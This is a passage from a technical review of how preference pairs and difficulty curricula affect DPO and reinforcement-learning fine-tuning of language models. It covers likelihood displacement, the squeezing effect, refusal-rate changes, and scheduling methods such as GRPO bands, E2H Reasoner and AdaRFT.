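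*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how little general benchmarks can reveal about methods of building preference pairs. It compares several methods, which take responses from the model itself, stronger models, humans or a mixture. With general prompts, Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% on five tests of knowledge and reasoning under every method. With safety prompts, the same methods gave attack success rates ranging from 16% to 64% on 100 adversarial requests.

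The safest models were trained on pairs in which the model had written both responses and a reward model had picked the best and worst. Using GPT-4o's response as the chosen one and the model's own as the rejected one raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 16% to 56%. The GPT-4o pairs are very easy. A linear classifier could tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned superficial differences between the two writers instead of what makes a response safe. Matching the responses' length, format or relevance did not make the model much safer, so the exact shortcut is unknown.

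This is a problem for any filter that keeps pairs with low validation loss, because pairs with an obvious shortcut would pass easily and could be the worst ones to keep in safety training. The hardest data also did worse than moderately hard data. Across six models, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could separate the two kinds of response moderately well, and more often when it could hardly separate them.

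Capacity probably matters less for refusals, too, because a model of 8 billion parameters can write a refusal even if it may never reliably add fifteen-digit numbers without writing out the steps. A hard pair in Kumar and colleagues' data therefore points to a gap in training more than a limit on ability, and deleting such pairs would remove the most useful training examples. Some disguised requests may still be too subtle for a small model to recognise.

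The datasets also differ in label quality. Kumar and colleagues' filtering should have left few reversed labels among their hardest pairs, whereas UltraFeedback is known to contain mislabeled pairs. The curriculum was much less reliable on Kumar and colleagues' noisier dataset.

The two approaches may also be closer in practice than they appear, because Staged-Competence trains far less on the hardest pairs in each bucket than on the easiest.

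## Why near-identical pairs can push a model the wrong way

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from hard pairs to the DPO loss. Because that loss depends only on the implicit margin, it can decrease while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report this.

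Near-identical pairs also raise the question of what the model learns from them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws. It gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

where π_w(y) and π_l(y) are the response's frequencies among the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a response only 10% more common among the chosen ones becomes 2.6 times as likely relative to the reference model. When the gap in quality is wide, the largest ratios mostly reflect quality. When it is narrow, they may reflect length, tone or a quirk of the reward model, and training amplifies those instead.

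### A three-word example

A language model summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state. Each possible next token has an output vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with output vectors No (1, 0), Never (1, −0.2) and Yes (0, 1), and the hidden state starts at (3, 0). Training raises the log-odds of No over Never by changing only the hidden state. The gradient of these log-odds is No's vector minus Never's, which is (0, 0.2). The first component cancels because No and Never share it, so the gradient is small and points toward Yes.

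| Hidden state | Log-odds of No over Never | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| (3, 1) | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| (3, 2) | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| (3, 3) | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| (3, 4) | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

The log-odds improve at every step, yet the model ends up answering Yes. This failure is hard to detect from the loss. With β = 0.1, the implicit margin at the end is only 0.08, and the pair's weight has dropped only from 0.050 to 0.048, so training would continue in the same direction.

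Training on No over Yes instead would move the hidden state along (1, −1). The same 0.8 gain in log-odds would require a much shorter move, to (3.4, −0.4). The probability of No would still fall slightly, from 0.49 to 0.47, but the lost probability would go to Never, which means nearly the same thing.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

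They first tested it on prompts that ask whether the model would make a given statement, using one-token answers. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Rising tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
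| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

The last row shows that displacement also happens with opposites, but there the probability went to other spellings of "yes". The shift to opposite meanings was brief. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the probability was on versions of "no" with a space in front. A run that stopped early could still have ended with the wrong answer.

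Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely. Many chosen responses became less likely only when the step used a whole dataset, which they attribute to interference between pairs with related meanings. Their single-pair result is compatible with the earlier one, despite seeming to disagree, because one step is much less training than 100 steps. No also gains probability at first in the three-word example.

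### The similarity score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's hidden states. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden states over all the tokens of the chosen response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Response length strongly affects the score because the hidden states for different responses mostly point in similar directions. If the hidden states were all identical, the score would be proportional to L⁺(L⁻ − L⁺), where L⁺ is the length of the chosen response and L⁻ is the length of the rejected one, so a rejected response longer than the chosen one would raise the score.

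To test the CHES score, they trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five levels of similarity. The chosen responses' log-probabilities rose at low scores and fell further as the score increased. Two simpler measures, edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the similarity of the final hidden states, did not predict which pairs caused displacement.

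### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more harmful requests. The experiment used self-generated negatives and a single round of training:

1. The model wrote two responses to each of about 370 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.
2. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals beat non-refusals.
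3. If both responses were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one.
4. The model trained on the pairs with DPO.

The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop was similar on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop did not come from trading safety for helpfulness.

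In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, like a pair of "No" and "Never". Training on these pairs moved probability from refusals to compliance. Training only on pairs with two harmful responses had the same effect.

This is the most direct evidence against making self-generated negatives harder and harder. A model that already refuses most requests will often produce two refusals, and a schedule that prioritises similar pairs would tend to select these.

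Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Five percent of this dataset is only about 18 pairs, so one pass over them is much less training than one pass over all 370. Less training could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose.

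Most low-scoring pairs had one refusal and one harmful response. A developer who already has refusal labels could find these pairs without using hidden states. The score should be more useful where no such labels exist, and it takes little enough compute to recalculate every round, since it needs only one forward pass over the data.

### The squeezing effect

A rejected response can also do damage if it is too unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that when training pushes down one output of a softmax, a gradient step of size η lowers that output's score by η(1 − π), where π is its probability. The step raises every other output's score by η times that output's probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

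The table works this out for four outputs and η = 1, leaving out the push on the chosen response:

| Output | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees less than 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.08, almost all of it from B and C. If B is the chosen response, pushing down D has made it less likely. Pushing down A instead makes B, C and D all more likely.

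Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability on the most likely output the squeezing effect. They looked for it in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on fixed datasets. The chosen responses, the rejected responses and rephrasings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model the chosen response and recorded its most likely token at each position. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. They suggest this is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long preference training.

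Later work confirms the mechanism in simple settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a softmax model with no language involved, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reproduces it with three classes and gives a formal proof. The second paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. Both have the same effect on the chosen response, but the kinds of pairs that cause them can be quite different.

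Squeezing is a reason to be careful with very easy pairs. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), it occurs when the model already gives the rejected response a low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the DPO weight may not shrink enough to stop training from pushing that probability down further. The lowest step of Jin and colleagues' ladder, an answer unrelated to the prompt, is probably such a negative. Fresh self-generated negatives should cause less squeezing, since the model has just sampled them and usually gives them a fairly high probability.

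### When the chosen response loses probability

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition that covers both kinds of harmful pair. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and a and b the weights that the loss gives them. Then the chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate

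a · |g⁺|² − b · (g⁺ · g⁻)

The first term is the effect of raising the chosen response's probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected one's. DPO sets a equal to b, so the chosen response loses probability whenever g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². The CHES score has the same form, with hidden states in place of gradients.

If ρ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, the condition becomes ρ|g⁻| > |g⁺|. Because ρ cannot exceed 1, the rejected response must have the larger gradient. At ρ = 0.5 its gradient has to be more than twice as large, but at ρ = 0.9 it only has to be about 11% larger. Near-identical pairs are risky because such a small difference is enough. Longer and less likely responses tend to have larger gradients, so a pair with an unlikely rejected response is also risky.

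### Changing the loss

The simplest remedy is to add a likelihood term, which rewards the model directly for making the chosen response more probable. In the condition above, this raises *a* relative to *b*. When Razin and colleagues added one in the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by similarity raised the refusal rate more.

Chen, Wu and colleagues adjust the two weights during training instead. The ratio a/b must lie between ρ|g⁻|/|g⁺| and |g⁻|/(ρ|g⁺|) for the rejected response to lose probability without the chosen one losing it too. If the rejected gradient is 20% larger and ρ is 0.9, the ratio must be between 1.08 and 1.33, so DPO's ratio of 1 is too low. At ρ = 0.99, the range shrinks to between 1.19 and 1.21. The method improved benchmark results in several settings, but probably no fixed weighting will work for near-identical pairs, because the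 acceptable range is narrow and differs from pair to pair.

Other methods limit the push on the rejected response. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that this push dominates the loss, and they bound it. The imbalance arises because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above 0. *Gradient-Gated DPO* shrinks the gradient when the rejected response is already very unlikely, and *SLIME* (2026) adds a term that stops the probability of rejected tokens from collapsing to zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) handles small-margin pairs separately with a method that needs no gradients.

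Ren and Sutherland kept the DPO loss unchanged but ran the supervised fine-tuning before it on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one, as judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69%. With Claude as the judge, its win rate rose from 47% to 60%.

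### Which side of the pair matters more

The quality of the chosen response seems to affect the model's final quality more than the rejected response does, even though the rejected response may dominate the loss. Pan, Cai and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on different combinations. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs, and the model scored 12.7% before training.

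| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Making the rejected response three ranks better lowered performance by 2.9 points on UltraFeedback and 1.3 on OpenAssistant. Making the chosen response three ranks worse lowered it by 10.7 and 5.7 points, respectively. In a separate test with identical chosen responses, widening the gap in quality improved performance by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

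They also explain why the difficulty of self-generated negatives might hardly matter in some setups. If a model samples responses y from its own distribution π, the average gradient of their log-probabilities is

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. When every pair has the same weight, the pushes on the rejected responses therefore cancel out on average, and only the push toward the chosen responses remains. This is the situation at the start of every round of SPIN. Pan, Cai and colleagues tested the prediction by keeping the chosen responses fixed and sampling the rejected ones from the current model. The result was close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, at 37.6% against 35.8% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% against 18.7% on OpenAssistant.

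The cancellation depends on the rejected responses being a random sample of the model's outputs. If a reward model picks the worst of several responses, or the model is prompted to give a flawed answer, the sample is no longer random and the difficulty of the rejected responses can matter again.

The source of the rejected responses had a larger effect than their quality. When the researchers replaced 10% of the UltraFeedback data with pairs that used the model's own responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, but the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change raised the win rate by only 1.9 points.

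Kim, Bai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to sample better responses. In their analysis, a response gains probability in proportion to how often it appears in the data, multiplied by the difference between its true chance of winning a comparison and the chance the model implies. At the start of a round, the model implies 50% for every pair. A response that truly wins 90% of its comparisons therefore gains eight times as much probability as an equally frequent one that wins 55%. Near-ties contribute little even when their labels are right on average, and good responses that never appear in the data contribute nothing.

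These results support improving the chosen responses before working on the rejected ones. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) does this by discarding pairs whose chosen response is poor. However, Pan, Cai and colleagues measured general ability rather than safety. Better answers from another model can make safety worse, as GPT-4o's responses did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### How wide the gap should be

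Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, measured the effect of the gap using self-generated pairs. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean μ and to one and two standard deviations σ above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, for 84 runs in all.

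Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ usually worked best. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points above the usual pairing of highest with lowest. The close pair of μ + 2σ and μ + σ reached only 34.6%. When the two responses were closest, the training loss hardly changed, so the model seemed unable to tell them apart. Pairing the highest with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting to obvious differences.

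Because sampling 200 responses takes a lot of compute, they recommend using the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2σ below the mean, so the recommended negative has a noticeably higher reward than the μ − 2σ negative that worked best in the experiment. The lowest of 200 is about 2.7σ below the mean, so the usual practice of drawing five to eight samples already avoids the extreme negatives that did worse here.

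The experiment covers one round. It supports using pairs with a moderate gap at the start of training, but keeping the gap moderate in a later round might require choosing different responses.

### When near-identical pairs are harmless

None of the 84 models, including those trained on the closest pairs, did worse than the model it started from. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability that leaves one of them will often go to another. Displacement is riskier when a model should refuse, because the main alternative to refusing is complying. It is also risky in mathematics, where few responses to a problem are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes.

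The argument also fails when two responses have similar wording but different hidden states in the model. Two solutions that differ by one digit may have a low CHES score, while two refusals can have a high one even if they share hardly any words. If both responses begin with the same words, the gradients for that shared opening cancel exactly, so only the text after the first difference affects the update. This may partly explain why APASI's hardest pairs, which kept 80% of the original sentences, trained better models than its easier ones. Similar ratings aren't a reliable sign of danger either, because responses with similar ratings don't necessarily have similar embeddings.

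A small margin therefore doesn't show whether a pair is worth keeping. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) addresses this with a stress test during training. The method shifts the model slightly in the direction that most reduces the current batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink the most. When some labels were corrupted, the corrupted pairs were overrepresented among those with the least weight. With 20% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 27.8%, compared with 25.1% for the similar method SimPO and 27.4% for Dr. DPO, which is designed for noisy labels. The test detects unstable pairs but doesn't measure displacement, so a correctly labeled pair of refusals might still pass it.

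## Does the order of difficulty matter? Evidence from reinforcement learning

Doubtful labels complicate most experiments on preference pairs, but mathematics problems with known answers largely avoid them. Researchers therefore often test curricula with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. These experiments vary the difficulty of prompts rather than the difficulty of preference pairs, and most use mathematics, logic puzzles or planning tasks.

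### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current model, often eight.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
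4. Raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the others, in proportion to the advantage.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt, although generating the answers took just as much compute.

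At a success rate of p, all eight answers score alike with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 43% at p = 0.9. Developers can skip prompts whose answers are likely to all score alike, or sample more answers to them. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) lists many methods of both kinds, all of which need an estimate of the model's current success rate. Sampling more answers can make a hard prompt useful for training. At p = 0.1, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 57% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 97% of the time.

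The success rate also affects the size of the average update. Let g₁ be the average gradient of the log-probability over right answers and g₀ the average over wrong ones. Without the division in step 3, the average update is

p(1 − p) · (g₁ − g₀)

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), leaves

√(p(1 − p)) · (g₁ − g₀)

so the signal shrinks more slowly toward the extremes. This holds for large groups. With eight answers, the signal at p = 0.9 is about 45% of its maximum instead of 60%, because so many groups are unanimous.

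Reward variance has the same formula as the Fisher information of a test question in the Rasch model. The DPO weight, β · σ(−m), behaves differently. If p stands for σ(m), the chance of a correct ranking that the implicit rewards imply, the weight is proportional to 1 − p. The last three columns give shares of each curve's maximum:

| Success rate | All eight answers score alike | GRPO signal (large groups) | Fisher information | DPO weight |
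|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 20% | 4% | 99% |
| 10% | 43% | 60% | 36% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 60% | 36% | 10% |
| 99% | 92% | 20% | 4% | 1% |

GRPO therefore has a safeguard that DPO lacks. Under GRPO, a prompt far beyond the model's ability wastes compute but leaves the model unchanged. DPO trains on a label for every pair, and it gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's implicit rewards contradict that label, even if the label is wrong. The reward-variance argument for preferring prompts that the model answers correctly half the time doesn't extend to pairs that it ranks correctly half the time.

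Part of the safeguard carries over to DPO when developers build pairs from a model's own right and wrong answers. If the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, they can't form such a pair, so the easiest and hardest prompts mostly drop out before training. The safeguard is weaker for open-ended requests, even in GRPO, because a reward model's scores almost never tie exactly and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Eight answers with scores between 0.70 and 0.71 can get advantages as large as eight with scores between 0 and 1.

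### Going beyond medium difficulty

If medium problems give the largest signal, a model might do best by training only on them. Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested this in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model answered each problem eight times and trained only on problems where the number of correct answers fell within a set range.

One group of runs kept the band at three to five right answers. Another moved through five overlapping bands, from five to seven right answers down to one to three, and changed band when the score on a reserved set of problems stopped improving. The results average three random seeds:

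| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO on all problems | 64.4% |
| Fixed medium band (3–5 right) | 64.5% |
| Easy-to-hard order set before training | 65.2% |
| Moving band, best checkpoint at 2–4 right | 65.9% |
| Moving band, after 100 more updates at 1–3 right | 64.1% |

Training only on medium problems was no better than using everything. Moving from medium to moderately harder problems added 1.4 points, and this moving band scored higher with all three seeds. The gap is small, since the standard error of a single score on the 1,319-problem test is about 1.3 points. If anything, though, the comparison is unfair to the moving band, because Li and colleagues chose its checkpoint using the reserved problems but reported the highest test score each other method reached at any point. The moving band's lead over the preset easy-to-hard order is only 0.7 points,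 mostly from one seed.

It is less clear that the hardest band caused the damage in the last row, because prolonged training on any narrow band may be harmful. With one seed, accuracy in the fixed medium band also fell by more than 2 points within 50 updates, without any change in difficulty. When training continued for another 100 updates at two to four right answers, the score on the reserved problems fell by 9 points with one seed and 12 with another. Also, no run stayed at the moderately hard level from the beginning, so the benefit could come from that level or from working up to it.

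### How quickly difficulty goes out of date

Li and colleagues also tracked 1,495 problems through a run of ordinary GRPO, sampling 32 answers to each problem at every checkpoint. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that began in the medium band, only 56 (21%) ended there, and 65% of the problems that ended in the band had started outside it.

Some of this turnover is measurement error. With 32 answers, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the band is only 25 points wide. Measuring the same model twice would probably move about a third of the problems out of the band. But 73% had left after 1,000 training steps and 79% by the end, so much of the turnover must be real.

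The ranking of the problems changed far less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last measurements. A set of medium problems chosen before training therefore goes out of date quickly, while an easy-to-hard order stays roughly right. This is somewhat reassuring for methods like Staged-Competence, which score their pairs only once. Still, problems can become easier before the model reaches them. In the run with a preset order, the problems due at step 5,500 had an average success rate of 40% when Li and colleagues made the schedule and 56% when the model reached them. The success rate on the hardest problems barely changed, from 14% to 15%.

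### Changing only the order

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of order more strictly. They trained six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly: chains of arithmetic steps, sums of several people's possessions, and puzzles about who is lying. The models trained on easier levels, and the tests included harder ones. For example, the models trained on arithmetic chains of one to five steps and were tested on chains of up to 18.

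They compared random order with four schedules. Two ran from easy to hard, either one level at a time or adding each new level to the earlier ones, and the other two were the reverse of these. Every schedule had the same number of updates. None had a consistent advantage over random order with GRPO, and the same was true of supervised fine-tuning. The following figures are GRPO results on arithmetic chains of 11 to 18 steps:

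| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training made a large difference, but the order of difficulty made almost none. The slight lead for easy-to-hard order disappeared on the hardest sums, where that order scored a point or two below random order for the two Llama models (52% against 53% and 85% against 87%) and the smaller Qwen3 model (58% against 59%).

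This is good evidence that a fixed schedule does little for final performance, even on problems harder than those in training. A fixed schedule could still speed up learning, because Mordig and colleagues compared results at the end of training. They also did not test schedules that respond to the model's progress. Li and colleagues did test one, but their moving band changed which problems counted, when they counted and when each stage ended. Their experiment can therefore show that the whole procedure works, but not that the order is responsible. They also tested only on the kind of problem the models had trained on.

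A strict order can even hurt performance. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a small model on a fixed budget of 220,000 reasoning tasks. Mixing all difficulties evenly worked best, three easy-to-hard stages did worse, and six stages did worse still. The staged schedules improved performance on harder problems but reduced it more elsewhere, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to forgetting at each change of stage. They also argue that earlier studies reporting gains from curricula did not hold the total budget fixed. Their result comes from one run per schedule on a 107-million-parameter model. *ReOrder-OPD* (2026) cites further comparisons in which neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order was always better.

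### Why random order may be enough

Random order may do well because reinforcement learning creates an order of its own. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse problems that require L steps in a row, with reward only for a correct final result. In their simplified model, the learning signal is proportional to

Δᴸ · (1 − Δ)

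where Δ is roughly the model's reliability on a single step. Suppose Δ is the same for short and long problems. At Δ = 0.9, a 5-step problem gives 68 times as much signal as a 45-step problem. At Δ = 0.99, it gives only 1.5 times as much. A model that trains on a random mixture therefore learns mostly from short problems at first, and the long ones start to contribute as it becomes more reliable.

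Huang and colleagues checked this with multiplication. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 updates. When the training data mixed every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another, without a schedule. Large gaps between the lengths led to long periods without progress. These results fit those of Mordig and colleagues, whose training data contained every level in its range, but Huang and colleagues do not offer them as an explanation for the failure of curricula.

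DPO does not sort its data in this way. At the start of a round, it gives an impossible pair the same weight as an easy one. Random order may therefore work less well for preference training than for GRPO, so a null result with GRPO is only weak evidence against curricula for preference pairs.

The mixture must include problems that the model can sometimes solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks. When the model trained only on hard problems, it solved none of them. Adding medium and easy problems did not help on the hard ones, but also adding trivial problems raised accuracy on them to 21%. All the levels were evenly mixed, so this gain came from including the trivial problems and not from the order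 of difficulty.

### Schedules with a gradual shift

Parashar and colleagues' own method, E2H Reasoner, changes the mixture gradually. In one version, the chance of drawing each difficulty level follows a bell curve whose centre moves from the easiest level to the hardest. Because the curve has some width, easier problems keep appearing for a while, which should limit forgetting. One setting controls the centre's speed and another controls the curve's width. A second version shifts the probabilities along a cosine curve and has no settings.

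These are the same model's scores on problems harder than those in its training data. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and MATH consists of competition problems:

| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixing | 5.3% | 9.2% | 25.7% |
| Strict easy-to-hard order | 0.7% | 12.6% | 25.6% |
| Problems near 50% success | 2.1% | 9.5% | 26.1% |
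| Bell curve, fast and wide | 7.3% | 7.3% | 26.5% |
| Bell curve, intermediate | 0.7% | 19.2% | 27.6% |
| Bell curve, slow and narrow | 0.0% | 10.2% | 26.3% |
| Cosine | 0.0% | 6.4% | 28.6% |

The intermediate bell curve doubled the score on Countdown, which is the best evidence here that a schedule can help on harder problems. But it nearly failed on Blocksworld, and no schedule was best on all three tasks. In their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three bell-curve settings, which makes the method look more dependable than it would be for a developer choosing a setting in advance. Some of the differences may also be noise, since the paper gives two figures for even mixing on Blocksworld, 5.3% and 2.6%.

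Training in strict order of difficulty was the riskiest choice. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 100% on trivial Blocksworld problems and 0% on all others. With an even mix of difficulties, it scored 39% on the hard problems.

### Schedules that respond to the model

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, let the model's success rate control the difficulty. Their method, AdaRFT, scores every problem from 0 to 100 before training, using another model's failure rate over 128 attempts. It then trains on the problems closest to a target difficulty T and adjusts the target after each batch:

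T ← T + 50 · tanh(2 · (average reward − 0.5))

T rises by 19 points if the model gets 70% of a batch right and falls by 19 points if it gets 30% right. The problems' scores stay fixed, so the method relies on their ranking staying roughly accurate, as it did in Li and colleagues' measurements.

They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. The comparison included a preset schedule that raised difficulty at a constant rate, and a filter that removed problems with success rates of 10% or less or 90% or more. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics tests after 100 steps:

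| Model and training data | Random order | Filtered | Preset schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mostly hard | 37.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| 1.5B, evenly spread | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| 1.5B, mostly easy | 38.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| 7B, mostly hard | 44.2% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| 7B, evenly spread | 44.7% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| 7B, mostly easy | 45.1% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 45.9% |

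The preset schedule did no better than random order on average, which agrees with Mordig and colleagues. AdaRFT did better in all six settings, by about 2 points on average. Random order needed 27% to 72% more steps to match the accuracy that AdaRFT had reached partway through training. These figures exclude the work of scoring the problems, and each result comes from a single run. AdaRFT also changes which problems the model sees, since its target difficulty may never reach the hardest ones. Part of the benefit could therefore come from the selection of problems rather than their order.

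A target of 50% success worked better than 20% or 80%, but the theory behind it is weak. Shi and colleagues cite a lower bound of p(1 − p)/(2τ²) on the distance between the starting model and the optimal one, where τ is the strength of the penalty for drift. They caution that it does not prove that learning is fastest at 50%. In fact, the formula is only an approximation for a strong penalty. The exact distance in their setup is

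log(1 − p + p · e^(1/τ)) − p/τ

At τ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this is 4.3, well below the supposed minimum of 12.5. At p = 0.1 it is 6.7, so with a weak penalty the model has to move further on hard prompts than on medium ones.

### Games, robots and self-generated tasks

Curricula that respond to the learner have a longer record in games and robotics, where researchers often test on unseen environments. Prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, replays the game levels where the agent's predictions of its own reward were furthest off. It improved scores on unseen levels in most Procgen benchmark games. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation and widened the range of physical conditions whenever the hand succeeded often enough. The real hand could then manipulate a Rubik's cube, although it completed the hardest scrambles only about 20% of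 the time.

PAIRED (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) generates new environments by having one agent design mazes that two others try to solve. The designer's reward is the difference between the two solvers' scores, so it gets no reward for an impossible maze, much as an impossible prompt produces no update in GRPO. Agents trained this way handled unfamiliar mazes better than agents trained on random ones. Later work found that replaying well-chosen random mazes could do even better, so a good selection rule may matter more than a sophisticated generator.

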